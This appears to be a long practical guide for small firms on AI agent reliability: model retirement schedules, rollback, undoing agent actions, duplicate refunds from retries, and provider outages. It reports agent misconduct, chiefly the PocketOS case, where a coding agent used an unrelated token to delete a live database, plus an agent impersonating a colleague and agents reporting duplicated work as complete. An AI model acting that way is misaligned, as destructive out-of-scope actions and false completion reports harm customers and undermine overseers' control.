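| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 30 to November 30, 2026 |
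| Google Cloud, stable models | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: retired June 1, 2026 |

OpenAI can cut short all three of its notice periods when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, and then promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. It has also given less than six months' notice without citing safety or compliance. On October 14, 2026, it announced that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would shut down three months later, on January 14.

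Anthropic has sometimes given far more than its minimum notice before retiring a model, including about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. But every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, so a firm should plan on two months.

Google retires models differently depending on where the firm buys them. Google Cloud, its service for businesses, announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access a month before that date. A firm that has moved away from a model may therefore be unable to go back to it from a new account.

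Notice periods vary widely on the Gemini API, Google's direct connection for developers. Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 15 weeks. On September 18, 2026, it told users of its Gemini 2.5 models that these were not deprecated and would remain until further notice. On November 2 it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and 29 days later, on December 1, it began sending their requests to newer models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Google is due to redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, in the same way on December 15, after two weeks' notice.

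Redirecting requests to a new model is less disruptive than refusing them, but the agent may still break or cost more to run. Google warned users of the two 2.5 models about changes to how requests must be written, and it bills redirected requests at the new model's rates. When Argon's requests move to Gemini 4 Carbon, the price per unit of text stays the same. But Carbon can produce more intermediate reasoning on hard tasks, which adds to the customer's bill and waiting time.

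The same model can also have different retirement dates on different services. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported finding a date of October 20, 2026 on Google Cloud and none on the Gemini API. Anthropic's dates don't apply to its models on Amazon Bedrock, a marketplace where Amazon sets its own. The firm's record of a known good state should therefore include the service the firm uses to access the model.

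OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model that is about to be retired. If the builder's company holds the account with the model provider, that company gets the email, and the heating firm depends on it to pass the news on. The firm can check the quote script's model itself. OpenAI lets software request a list of models that includes any shutdown dates, and Anthropic's console can export a record of which models each key has used. A monthly calendar reminder to check would be enough, since it would leave at least half of a 60-day notice.

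### How long a pinned version lasts

A model's approximate lifetime is the time between the date in its name and its retirement date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is dated September 29, 2025, and Anthropic retired it on November 30, 2026, 14 months later. GPT-5 is dated August 7, 2025, and shuts down on December 11, 2026, 16 months later.

| Model | Date in the name | Retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
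| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 17, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | Nearly 15 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |

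The date in a model's name can fall shortly before customers get access, so its usable lifetime may be a few weeks shorter. GPT-4o's 29 months looks unusually long compared with the newer models, and a firm that pins a model today should expect it to last between 12 and 17 months from its release.

A firm gets only the part of that lifetime that is left when it starts using the model. If the quote script's author had chosen GPT-5 in January 2026, when the model was five months old, the script would have had 11 months. Anthropic helps firms choose by publishing the earliest possible retirement date for each current model. The date is November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2 and February 5, 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a script built on Opus 4.6 in December 2026 might need a new model within about two months.

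A provider's suggested replacement may not last long either. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 nano's retirement in June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.4 nano, according to the list quoted in *Clarification needed*. In October it scheduled that model for retirement too, on April 1, 2027, and it now recommends GPT-6 Luna. A customer who followed the first recommendation immediately would have to switch models twice within ten months.

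Each move requires two hours of testing, with thirty fixed emails and thirty fresh ones at two minutes each. The heating firm would do this roughly once a year at Claude Sonnet 4.5's pace, and six or seven times a year at Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

A provider's notice period can also come at a bad time. Anthropic's notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from the end of September to the end of November, when people were turning their heating on. A heating firm would do better to change models each summer, whether or not its provider has announced anything, and keep the old model available for a few weeks in case the new one works badly.

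### Old settings on a new model

A firm that can't restore the old model may try its saved instructions and settings on a newer one, but the newer model may not accept them. Many older scripts set a "temperature", a number that controls how much a model's answers vary, often a low one to make an agent more predictable. Anthropic removed this setting and two related ones in the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and a request to that version that includes any of them returns an error. Earlier API versions still accept them, but return the same error if a script sets any of them to a non-default value on Claude 4.7 or a later model.

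Because of this, rolling back the quote script could stop it from working. Suppose its author saved a working copy in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a temperature of 0.2. After November 30, 2026, that copy fails because the model is gone. If the author changes only the model's name, to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the copy still fails because of the temperature setting. Deleting the setting gets the script running again, but its drafts may then vary more than before, and the author will have to run the test cases to find out whether that matters.

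Other providers have made similar changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't support a custom temperature. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting without reporting an error, according to Google Cloud, though they reject some other settings and some older forms of request. An ignored setting causes more trouble than a rejected one because the script appears to work, so nobody has a reason to check it.

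### Who can restore what

The firm's ability to go back depends heavily on how it deployed the agent.

| | Code that calls a model API | Agent made in a builder | Packaged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the version history | Whoever keeps the script's files | Staff with editing access, if the builder keeps one | The vendor |
| Who can restore the instructions | The firm | The firm, from the builder's history or its own copy | The vendor, apart from the firm's few settings |
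| Who can restore the model | The firm, until the provider retires it | The firm, while the builder still offers it | The vendor |
| Who can restore the product's release | The firm, for software it installed itself | The vendor | The vendor |

A firm that uses its own code has the most choice, provided somebody saved the old files. In agent-building products, staff can often open a history and pick a date, but this may not restore the whole agent. In OpenAI's builder, for example, republishing an earlier version doesn't bring back a model that the product no longer offers.

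Tools for building agents can drop a model long before the API does. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after the model's release. The withdrawal included custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. Developers can use GPT-5.1 through the API until April 1, 2027, nearly 13 months longer. Business customers also lost GPT-4o from their custom GPTs in April 2026, nine months before its API shutdown. Someone who had saved the instructions for a custom GPT could paste them back in, but could no longer choose the model they had written them for.

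Other builders leave the change to the customer. Make, which people use to link apps and AI models into automated "scenarios", warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any scenario using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date until its owner picked a replacement. An old copy of such a scenario still names the retired model, so restoring it today would produce an error. The owner would have to change the model and test the scenario as if it were new. A firm choosing a builder should ask whether it can pin a model, how long the builder keeps old versions, and whether those versions include tool settings and memory as well as instructions.

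A firm that buys a packaged agent usually can't choose which version it runs. The heating firm can save its own few settings for the phone agent, such as opening hours and the call-out charge, but the vendor decides which model answers the phone and when it changes. The firm can still detect changes by having somebody in the office ring the agent every Monday, ask the same five questions and write down the answers, which would take about fifteen minutes. If the agent starts quoting the wrong charge, the vendor's support staff can use the dated notes to narrow their search for the cause to a single week.

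## Undoing what the agent has already done

Republishing Thursday's version corrects the email agent's refund rule, but it doesn't recover the $2,790 already paid to 31 customers or recall the emails that told them they were owed it.

Restoring an agent can add to the damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent transferred $500 at a simulated bank, crashed, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The restored agent had no record of the payment, so it paid again under a new reference number, and the bank accepted the second payment as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Before restarting an agent partway through a job, somebody should check which steps have already taken effect.

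In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed agent runs. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that had to get a link from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", messaged someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring that agent would not have changed the account's name back.

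### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

A firm can reverse some effects exactly. If the quote script overwrites a customer's phone number and the office has the old one, somebody can type it back in. The firm can only compensate for other effects by taking a further action, such as refunding a customer charged twice. The customer ends up with the right balance but was short of money for a few days. The firm can neither reverse a disclosure nor compensate for it. If the email agent sends one customer's address and alarm code to another, the firm can apologise and the first customer can change the code, but the recipient has already read the message.

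Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody saved the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is doing the restoring already has the access to write it back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can show what a deleted record contained without giving anyone a way to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for how freely an agent may act in each.

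| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Putting the saved state back | Act, then tell somebody | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
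| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 21.5% |

The shares come from 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. Most of the tools (62.1%) need no undo because they only read information. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are irreversible. These figures don't reflect how often an agent uses each tool. The heating firm's email agent may have a dozen harmless lookup tools, but it uses an irreversible one 120 times a day to send messages.

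The labels are also drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but he put only two tools in that class. Sufi is a coauthor and worked from AI suggestions, so his review isn't an independent check and doesn't show which set of labels is right. It does suggest that people are quick to call an action restorable and change their minds when they think about who else might have seen the result.

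Notifications account for some of this disagreement. Under the study's rules, a message meant for an outsider counts as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy. If a change merely triggers a notification, its classification depends on whether the change itself can be reversed. Moving a calendar entry would therefore count as restorable, even though the calendar emails everyone invited.

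An action's class doesn't measure how much harm the action could do, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that it does. An email confirming a ten o'clock visit is irreversible but nearly always harmless. If the heating firm followed the suggested rule literally, somebody would have to approve every email, and the agent would save little work. The classes are more useful for deciding what to prepare before an agent starts work.

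### Backups and later work

A firm can restore a file or record from a backup, but doing so may also remove work that people have done since the backup was made. Suppose the quote script wrongly changes the firm's price list on Monday, and the bookkeeper adds a new pump to the list on Tuesday. Restoring Monday morning's copy undoes the script's change but also deletes the pump.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of recovering a text file after an agent's edit, using four versions of the file. All three worked when nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. When a colleague had later edited a different paragraph, restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A second, more cautious method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, so it left the agent's mistake in place. The third method compared the saved copy, the agent's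 version and the current version, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to fix.

The same problem occurred in a test on a small database. An agent created a table, somebody added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work removed the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original would have shown a perfect recovery. The test covered only a few constructed cases, with the edits made one after another, so it doesn't show how often later work is lost in practice. But any shared file or record can be changed by someone else after an agent has worked on it.

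A small firm can follow the same method by hand:

1. Before the agent may edit a file, save a copy where the agent cannot reach it, and check that the copy opens.
2. After a mistake, keep a copy of the current file as well.
3. Look in the file's history for changes made after the agent's.
4. If there are none, restore the saved copy. If there are some, correct only what the agent changed.

The check in step 1 matters because a backup can fail silently. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an edit counts as restorable only after the software confirms that it has saved the earlier state. In their test, edits without that confirmation were treated as irreversible and withheld.

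### How a retry pays twice

An agent can also make the same payment twice because it never learned that the first attempt had worked. Suppose the email agent owes a customer a genuine refund of $90 on a $250 bill:

1. The agent asks the payment service to refund $90.
2. The service pays the customer and sends a confirmation.
3. The connection drops and the confirmation never arrives.
4. The agent gets a timeout error, which looks the same whether or not the refund went through.
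5. The agent sends the request again, and the service pays another $90.

The customer has now received $180, and the ledger shows two ordinary refunds. A service that caps refunds at the amount paid would block a second full refund, but not this one, because the $180 total is less than the $250 the customer paid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on twelve tasks, deliberately losing the confirmation of an action that had succeeded. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The paper gives the example of an agent that charges a $1,200 subscription renewal twice in this way. Across the three recovery methods, the agents recovered correctly in only 47% of the trials where they could do the task under normal conditions.

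Larger models do better because they usually check before retrying. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through nearly 26,000 simulated episodes with faults in billing, email and other services. When told to do everything exactly once, the six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases where only the confirmation had gone missing. They checked the outside service, saw that the action had gone through, and did not repeat it.

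Checking fails if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and then both arrive. The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of these cases. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

Waiting longer helps only if the wait is longer than the delay. Li's late requests arrived after 90 seconds. In a test with four of the models, a rule that made agents wait two minutes before checking cut duplicates from 61% of cases to 1%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

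A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to a request. The payment service stores the label, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it returns the original result without paying again. When Li made keys available for every action that could be duplicated, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

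Keys work only if the service supports them. In Sah and colleagues' tests, keys eliminated duplicates at the three services that supported them and made no difference at the others. In Li's simulation, which follows common commercial practice, charges supported keys but emails did not. Where keys are unavailable, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking with the service before retrying, but notes that requests sent close together may still produce a duplicate.

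The software around the model should create the key, because a model may write a new one for each attempt. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, saw this happen in a small trial with one model, and the keys did not noticeably reduce harm. They also considered recognising repeated actions by their content. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries they studied, but would also have matched necessary actions in 30 episodes. For the heating firm, a key based on the job number and the type of refund would probably work better. A second genuine refund of the same type on the same job would then need a person, which seems reasonable.

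The office manager can't add keys to a builder that lacks them, but she can ask its vendor whether the refund tool sends the same key when it retries. If it doesn't, or if nobody can tell her, she should turn off automatic retries for any step that moves money or sends a message. Li found that automatic retries in the connecting software cut the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once, from 72% to 50%. Zheng and colleagues list repeated charges after retries among the problems n8n users have reported.

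She should also compare refunds with job numbers in the payment ledger, because the agent's report won't reveal most duplicates. Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something.

### Compensating actions and a log of effects

To compensate for an agent's actions, the firm needs to know what they were. A log of effects lists everything the agent has sent out, with the time, the amount or content, the recipient and the other service's reference number. The run history in a builder may show only what the agent tried to do. According to Wang and colleagues, agent frameworks often keep no record of which effects have already gone out.

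*ACRFence* proposes using such a log after a restore. A second model would compare each new request with the earlier ones. If the amount and recipient matched, the agent would get the old result back instead of making a new payment. Zheng and colleagues have not built this part yet, and the second model could make mistakes.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that also carries out the compensation. The software logs each tool call before the call runs and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "create booking" with "cancel booking". When an error occurs, it finds the reversing actions, fills in their details from the log and runs them. If a tool has no pair, the software treats it as having no side effects. This is dangerous for a firm whose agent sends email, because a sent email has effects but no action can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi treat unrecognised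 actions as irreversible, which is safer.

The office manager can do much the same with a spreadsheet:

1. Export the payment ledger, the sent folder, the calendar history and the change history of the job records, from the start of the fault until the confirmed stop.
2. List every effect on its own line, with its job number.
3. Deal first with anything that can still be stopped, such as an unsent email, a pending refund or a visit booked for this afternoon.
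4. Restore, compensate or send a correction, depending on the effect.
5. Write down each correction as soon as somebody makes it.

Step 5 keeps staff from repeating the agent's mistake. If two people work through the list without marking it, a customer may get two apologies or two credits.

The agent should not do the cleanup itself. Trofimov and Novikov studied cases in simulated apps where an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries that followed did further harm, give or take about ten percentage points. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted a user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The agents almost never repaired this harm. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app, so the rate for a mailbox or calendar could be quite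 different.

### What recovery systems achieve in tests

Researchers have worked far more on helping agents remember things than on helping them recover. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored information had gone wrong, or what it cost. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's memory or undo a half-finished task, so fewer still deal with effects such as payments. The review doesn't cover the whole field, but its searches deliberately looked for work on rollback, so it probably doesn't understate the amount by much.

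Newer systems report success rates, and the results are good for files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint, restoring both its working files and its record of the task, with a note on what went wrong. With it, GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a test starting from 50 runs that were already stuck, agents using the system rescued 30%, compared with 8% for agents that carried on without it.

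When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's record but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. An agent does worse when it loses the record of its mistakes but still has to work with their results. The full system avoids this problem for files in one folder, but it can't reverse network requests or anything that happened in outside services, where the heating firm's agents do nearly all their work.

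*Atomix* (2026) covers some of those effects by retrying failed calls, compensating for reversible ones and filtering out duplicates. It helped most when an action succeeded but its confirmation failed to return, the same fault that causes the double refund. Its overall advantage is less clear, because on 30 simulated retail tasks, replaying from a checkpoint alone succeeded 53% of the time, statistically tied with the full system.

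### The nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

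PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower types of token but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the API took effect at once, with no confirmation.

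The backups that PocketOS could see were in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation listed this limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The most recent copy PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

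Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion, and Tom's Hardware reproduced the announcement. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours.

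PocketOS could not have done this itself and, for more than 30 hours, did not know whether Railway could. Other customers got different answers. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a customer who needed a restore point from before April 13, 2026 that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business that had deleted data inside its database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway kept a snapshot for that situation. A firm should not rely on a vendor's goodwill to recover its data, and the contract largely determines who bears the loss if recovery fails.

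When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed and broken its rules. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes, a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The token, the API and the location of the backups explain more of what happened.

The rental firms lost their bookings to an agent they had not deployed. The heating firm could lose its job records the same way if an agent at its scheduling software vendor deleted them. A nightly export to a drive that neither the vendor nor any agent can reach would limit the loss to about a day's work. At 15 quotes a day, five days a week, a three-month-old copy would be missing nearly a thousand quotes.

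### Sorting the heating firm's actions

The heating firm can sort its agents' actions into Waghmare and Sufi's classes in an afternoon. The same action may fall into different classes depending on what the firm has prepared and who has seen the result.

| Action | Class | How to undo it | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar booking | Restorable until the customer knows, then compensable | Delete it, or ring and offer another time | Calendar history, a phone number in each entry |
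| Refund | Hard to recover | Ask the customer to return the money | A spending cap, a key for each refund, job numbers in the ledger |
| Email to a customer | Irreversible | Send a correction | A delay before sending, a draft correction |
| Record edit | Restorable if the old value exists | Put it back, keeping later changes | Change history, a nightly export |
| Deletion | Irreversible without a usable copy | Restore from a recycle bin or backup | No permission to delete, a tested backup elsewhere |

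The study's rule on notifications seems too generous for the booking. Deleting the calendar entry won't give a customer back the morning they took off to wait for an engineer. An early phone call may be enough if the firm learns of the mistake before the visit, but afterwards it may want to offer a free service.

A firm can usually compensate for a wrong charge with a refund, but it normally can't take back a wrong refund without the customer's agreement. Requiring approval before the agent issues a refund is therefore more useful than any method of recovering the money afterward.

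If the mailbox or builder can hold outgoing messages for an hour, the office could cancel any still waiting, which would be about five at any moment. The delay would have made almost no difference over the faulty weekend, when the agent answered 310 messages before anybody looked.

How easily a deletion can be undone depends almost entirely on the backup. A deleted job record is restorable if the office can open the recycle bin, but hard to recover, as PocketOS's database was, if only the software vendor can retrieve it. None of the three agents needs to delete anything, so the firm should not give them permission to, and should keep the backup for mistakes by people and vendors.

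The weekend's refunds show what compensation costs. At the usual rate of one refund for every ten messages, the ledger holds about 31 genuine refunds as well as the 31 mistaken ones. Checking all 62 at two minutes each takes about two hours and costs $52 in office time. Asking the 31 customers who got mistaken refunds to return the money, at ten minutes each, takes a little over five hours and costs $129. If half of them return it, the firm recovers about $1,400, or roughly $1,270 after the cost of asking.

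Losing three customers worth $420 each would cancel that gain. The office manager might reasonably let all 31 customers keep the money, but she should still send them a short note saying that the refund was a mistake and that call-out fees are normally refundable only if the engineer fails to turn up. Otherwise, they will expect a refund next time and have an email from the firm to support their claim.

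## Provider outages and the value of a second provider

When the office manager stops the email agent, she picks the moment, cancels the waiting tasks and decides when the agent starts again. In an outage, a failure at another company stops the agent, and she makes none of these decisions. The outage may happen on the busiest morning of the winter or in the middle of a job, and the agent may start again without anyone at the firm restarting it.

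A job the agent leaves half done can cause more trouble than one it never started. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, points out that one failed request from a long-running agent can represent minutes of work and several tool calls, with some changes already made. If the email agent's model fails after the agent has paid a refund but before it has told the customer, the customer may write again and get a second refund.

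During an outage at Anthropic on November 13, 2026, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran, according to Anthropic's status page. The office manager should therefore pause the agent as soon as she learns of an outage, or revoke its credentials if the builder is down too, and check for half-finished jobs before she turns it back on.

### The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026

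On the morning of Thursday, September 3, three large AI services failed within about 80 minutes of each other.

| Service | Main outage (UTC) | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:26 to 16:16 | Website, API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 to about 17:00 | Website, apps, Grok on X, API in two US regions | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
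| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 14:43 to 15:17 | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | A routing error |

ChatGPT's worst 34 minutes fell entirely within Claude's outage. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted its first notice at 14:58, a quarter of an hour after the errors began, and later recorded a second period of errors. Google's Gemini may also have failed. Tauschek mentions outside monitoring that showed a short rise in failed requests, but Google never posted an incident.

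Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its computers, without naming them. One customer is Anthropic, which agreed to rent all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre called Colossus 1, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. The Memphis failure may therefore have brought down part of Claude, but Anthropic did not name an outside supplier. Some users on X guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI attributed the problem to a routing error and did not mention extra traffic.

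Claude was down from 9:26 a.m. until 12:16 p.m. Eastern time. In that time the heating firm would have received about 14 emails and 16 calls. Staff who switched to ChatGPT at 10:45 would have found it failing too. But OpenAI listed only ChatGPT and Codex components as affected, so a script that switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's would probably have kept working.

### When the mailbox fails

An agent also stops working when the software it depends on fails. Ten weeks later, Microsoft 365, which many firms use for email and files, broke down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day. Most users could not open their mailboxes in any version of Outlook. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the connections that other software uses to reach a mailbox also failed, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive were affected. The length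 of the outage varied by customer, and Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, put his own loss of email at nearly 18 hours.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that customers use to reach their email. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers locked up under that load. Microsoft's systems automatically sent the traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up as well, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change did not help because the faulty change was more than three months old.

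A second AI provider would not have helped the heating firm's email agent if its mailbox was with Microsoft. Claude's tools for Microsoft mail, calendars and search returned errors for many requests throughout the outage, and any other model would have had the same problem. On the Friday, Claude also ran badly for about two and a half hours, so a firm that used both Claude and Microsoft had two failures at once. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no sign that the month's big outages were connected.

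Microsoft delayed incoming email but did not lose it, so at five messages an hour, the email agent would face a backlog of about 120 when service returned. Some of the customers who wrote will have phoned in the meantime, and the agent may offer a visit to somebody whose boiler an engineer has already repaired. Two days' refunds would also fall on one day and might reach the $1,000 daily cap. The office manager should keep the agent off until the backlog has arrived, pull out the urgent and outdated messages, and then let the agent answer the rest.

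### Turning uptime into hours

Providers publish uptime as a percentage, usually over the last 90 days, which is 2,160 hours:

hours down = (100% − uptime) × 2,160

| Service | 90 days up to | Uptime | Hours down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | March 31, 2026 | 99.04% | 20.7 |
| Claude API | June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude API | August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 |
| Claude API | September 4, 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 |
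| OpenAI APIs | March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 |
| OpenAI APIs | September 4, 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | September 4, 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 |

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the September figures from the providers' status pages the day after the three services failed. The Claude API's downtime roughly halved between March and September. The table also shows that downtime can differ a lot between two products from one company. An agent running inside ChatGPT would have lost about six times as many hours as a script using OpenAI's API.

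These hours are averages. OpenAI notes on its status page that its figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. If one request in ten fails for ten hours, such an average shows about one hour of downtime, even for a firm whose requests all failed throughout the ten hours.

On July 23, 2026, a fault at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers caused errors for some ChatGPT and API users over nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI's account. The API's downtime total for the 90 days that include that date is 1.3 hours, so it counts only a small part of the outage.

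Counting incident hours, by contrast, overstates downtime. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) adds up every hour in which OpenAI had any API incident open, however small. The total was 301 hours in July, or 40% of the month, and 41 hours in September, or 6%. Most customers would have noticed nothing in most of those hours. An ordinary firm's experience probably lies between the two measures, much closer to the published uptime.

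Slow answers are harder to classify. OpenAI reported that on the night of June 2, some requests to its API took longer than normal to begin producing a reply. An agent that gives up after thirty seconds fails if the answer takes forty.

Providers also decide what to report. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) warns that a company may list more incidents only because it is more open about them, so some of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may come from their reporting. Status pages can fail too. Anthropic says that its page had a faulty security certificate on August 14 and that some users could not reach it for about three hours.

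The heating firm can get a better answer by testing its own connection. The quote script's author could set up a small program that sends the model a short request every five minutes and texts the office after three failures in a row. The office would then know about an outage within 15 minutes, whatever the status page shows.

### How often two providers fail together

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, about what the Claude API's September figure implies. In 90 days, which is 129,600 minutes, a firm that uses only one of them loses 648 minutes, or nearly 11 hours. If their failures are independent, meaning that an outage at one makes an outage at the other no more likely, the two are down together for

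0.005 × 0.005 × 129,600 = 3.2 minutes

ChatGPT and Claude were down together for 34 minutes on the morning of September 3. This doesn't by itself prove that their failures are linked. If their failures were independent and all their shared downtime came in 34-minute blocks, an overlap of that length would still happen about once every two and a half years.

There are better reasons to doubt that providers fail independently. Competing companies often rent computers from the same suppliers, and Tauschek lists several occasions when one fault spread this way. In June 2025, a bad update at Google Cloud also disabled services at Cloudflare, which many firms use to run and protect their websites. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Atlassian's products, so a firm could have lost its AI and its staff chat at the same time. Heavy use during American business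 hours also strains every provider at once. When one service fails, its customers and their automatic retries may move to another, adding to its load.

A customer can't easily find out which suppliers two providers share, but a second provider is still useful if their failures are linked. Suppose the second provider is down for 5% of the first one's downtime, ten times the 0.5% expected if their failures were unrelated. Shared downtime would rise to 32 minutes in 90 days, roughly equivalent to one outage like that of September 3 every quarter. The firm would still avoid 95% of the 648 minutes it loses with one provider. The work of switching and the new faults it introduces are stronger arguments against a second provider than linked failures are.

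Using two products from one company still means relying on one provider. An outage on July 25, 2026 hit OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and Codex together, the company's fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web (2026).

A firm can also buy the same model through a different company. Anthropic's status page lists Claude on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds separately from Anthropic's own API. The firm has less to test because the model is the same, but a fault in the model, or in systems Anthropic runs for all of these services, could still affect every one of them.

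### How to switch providers

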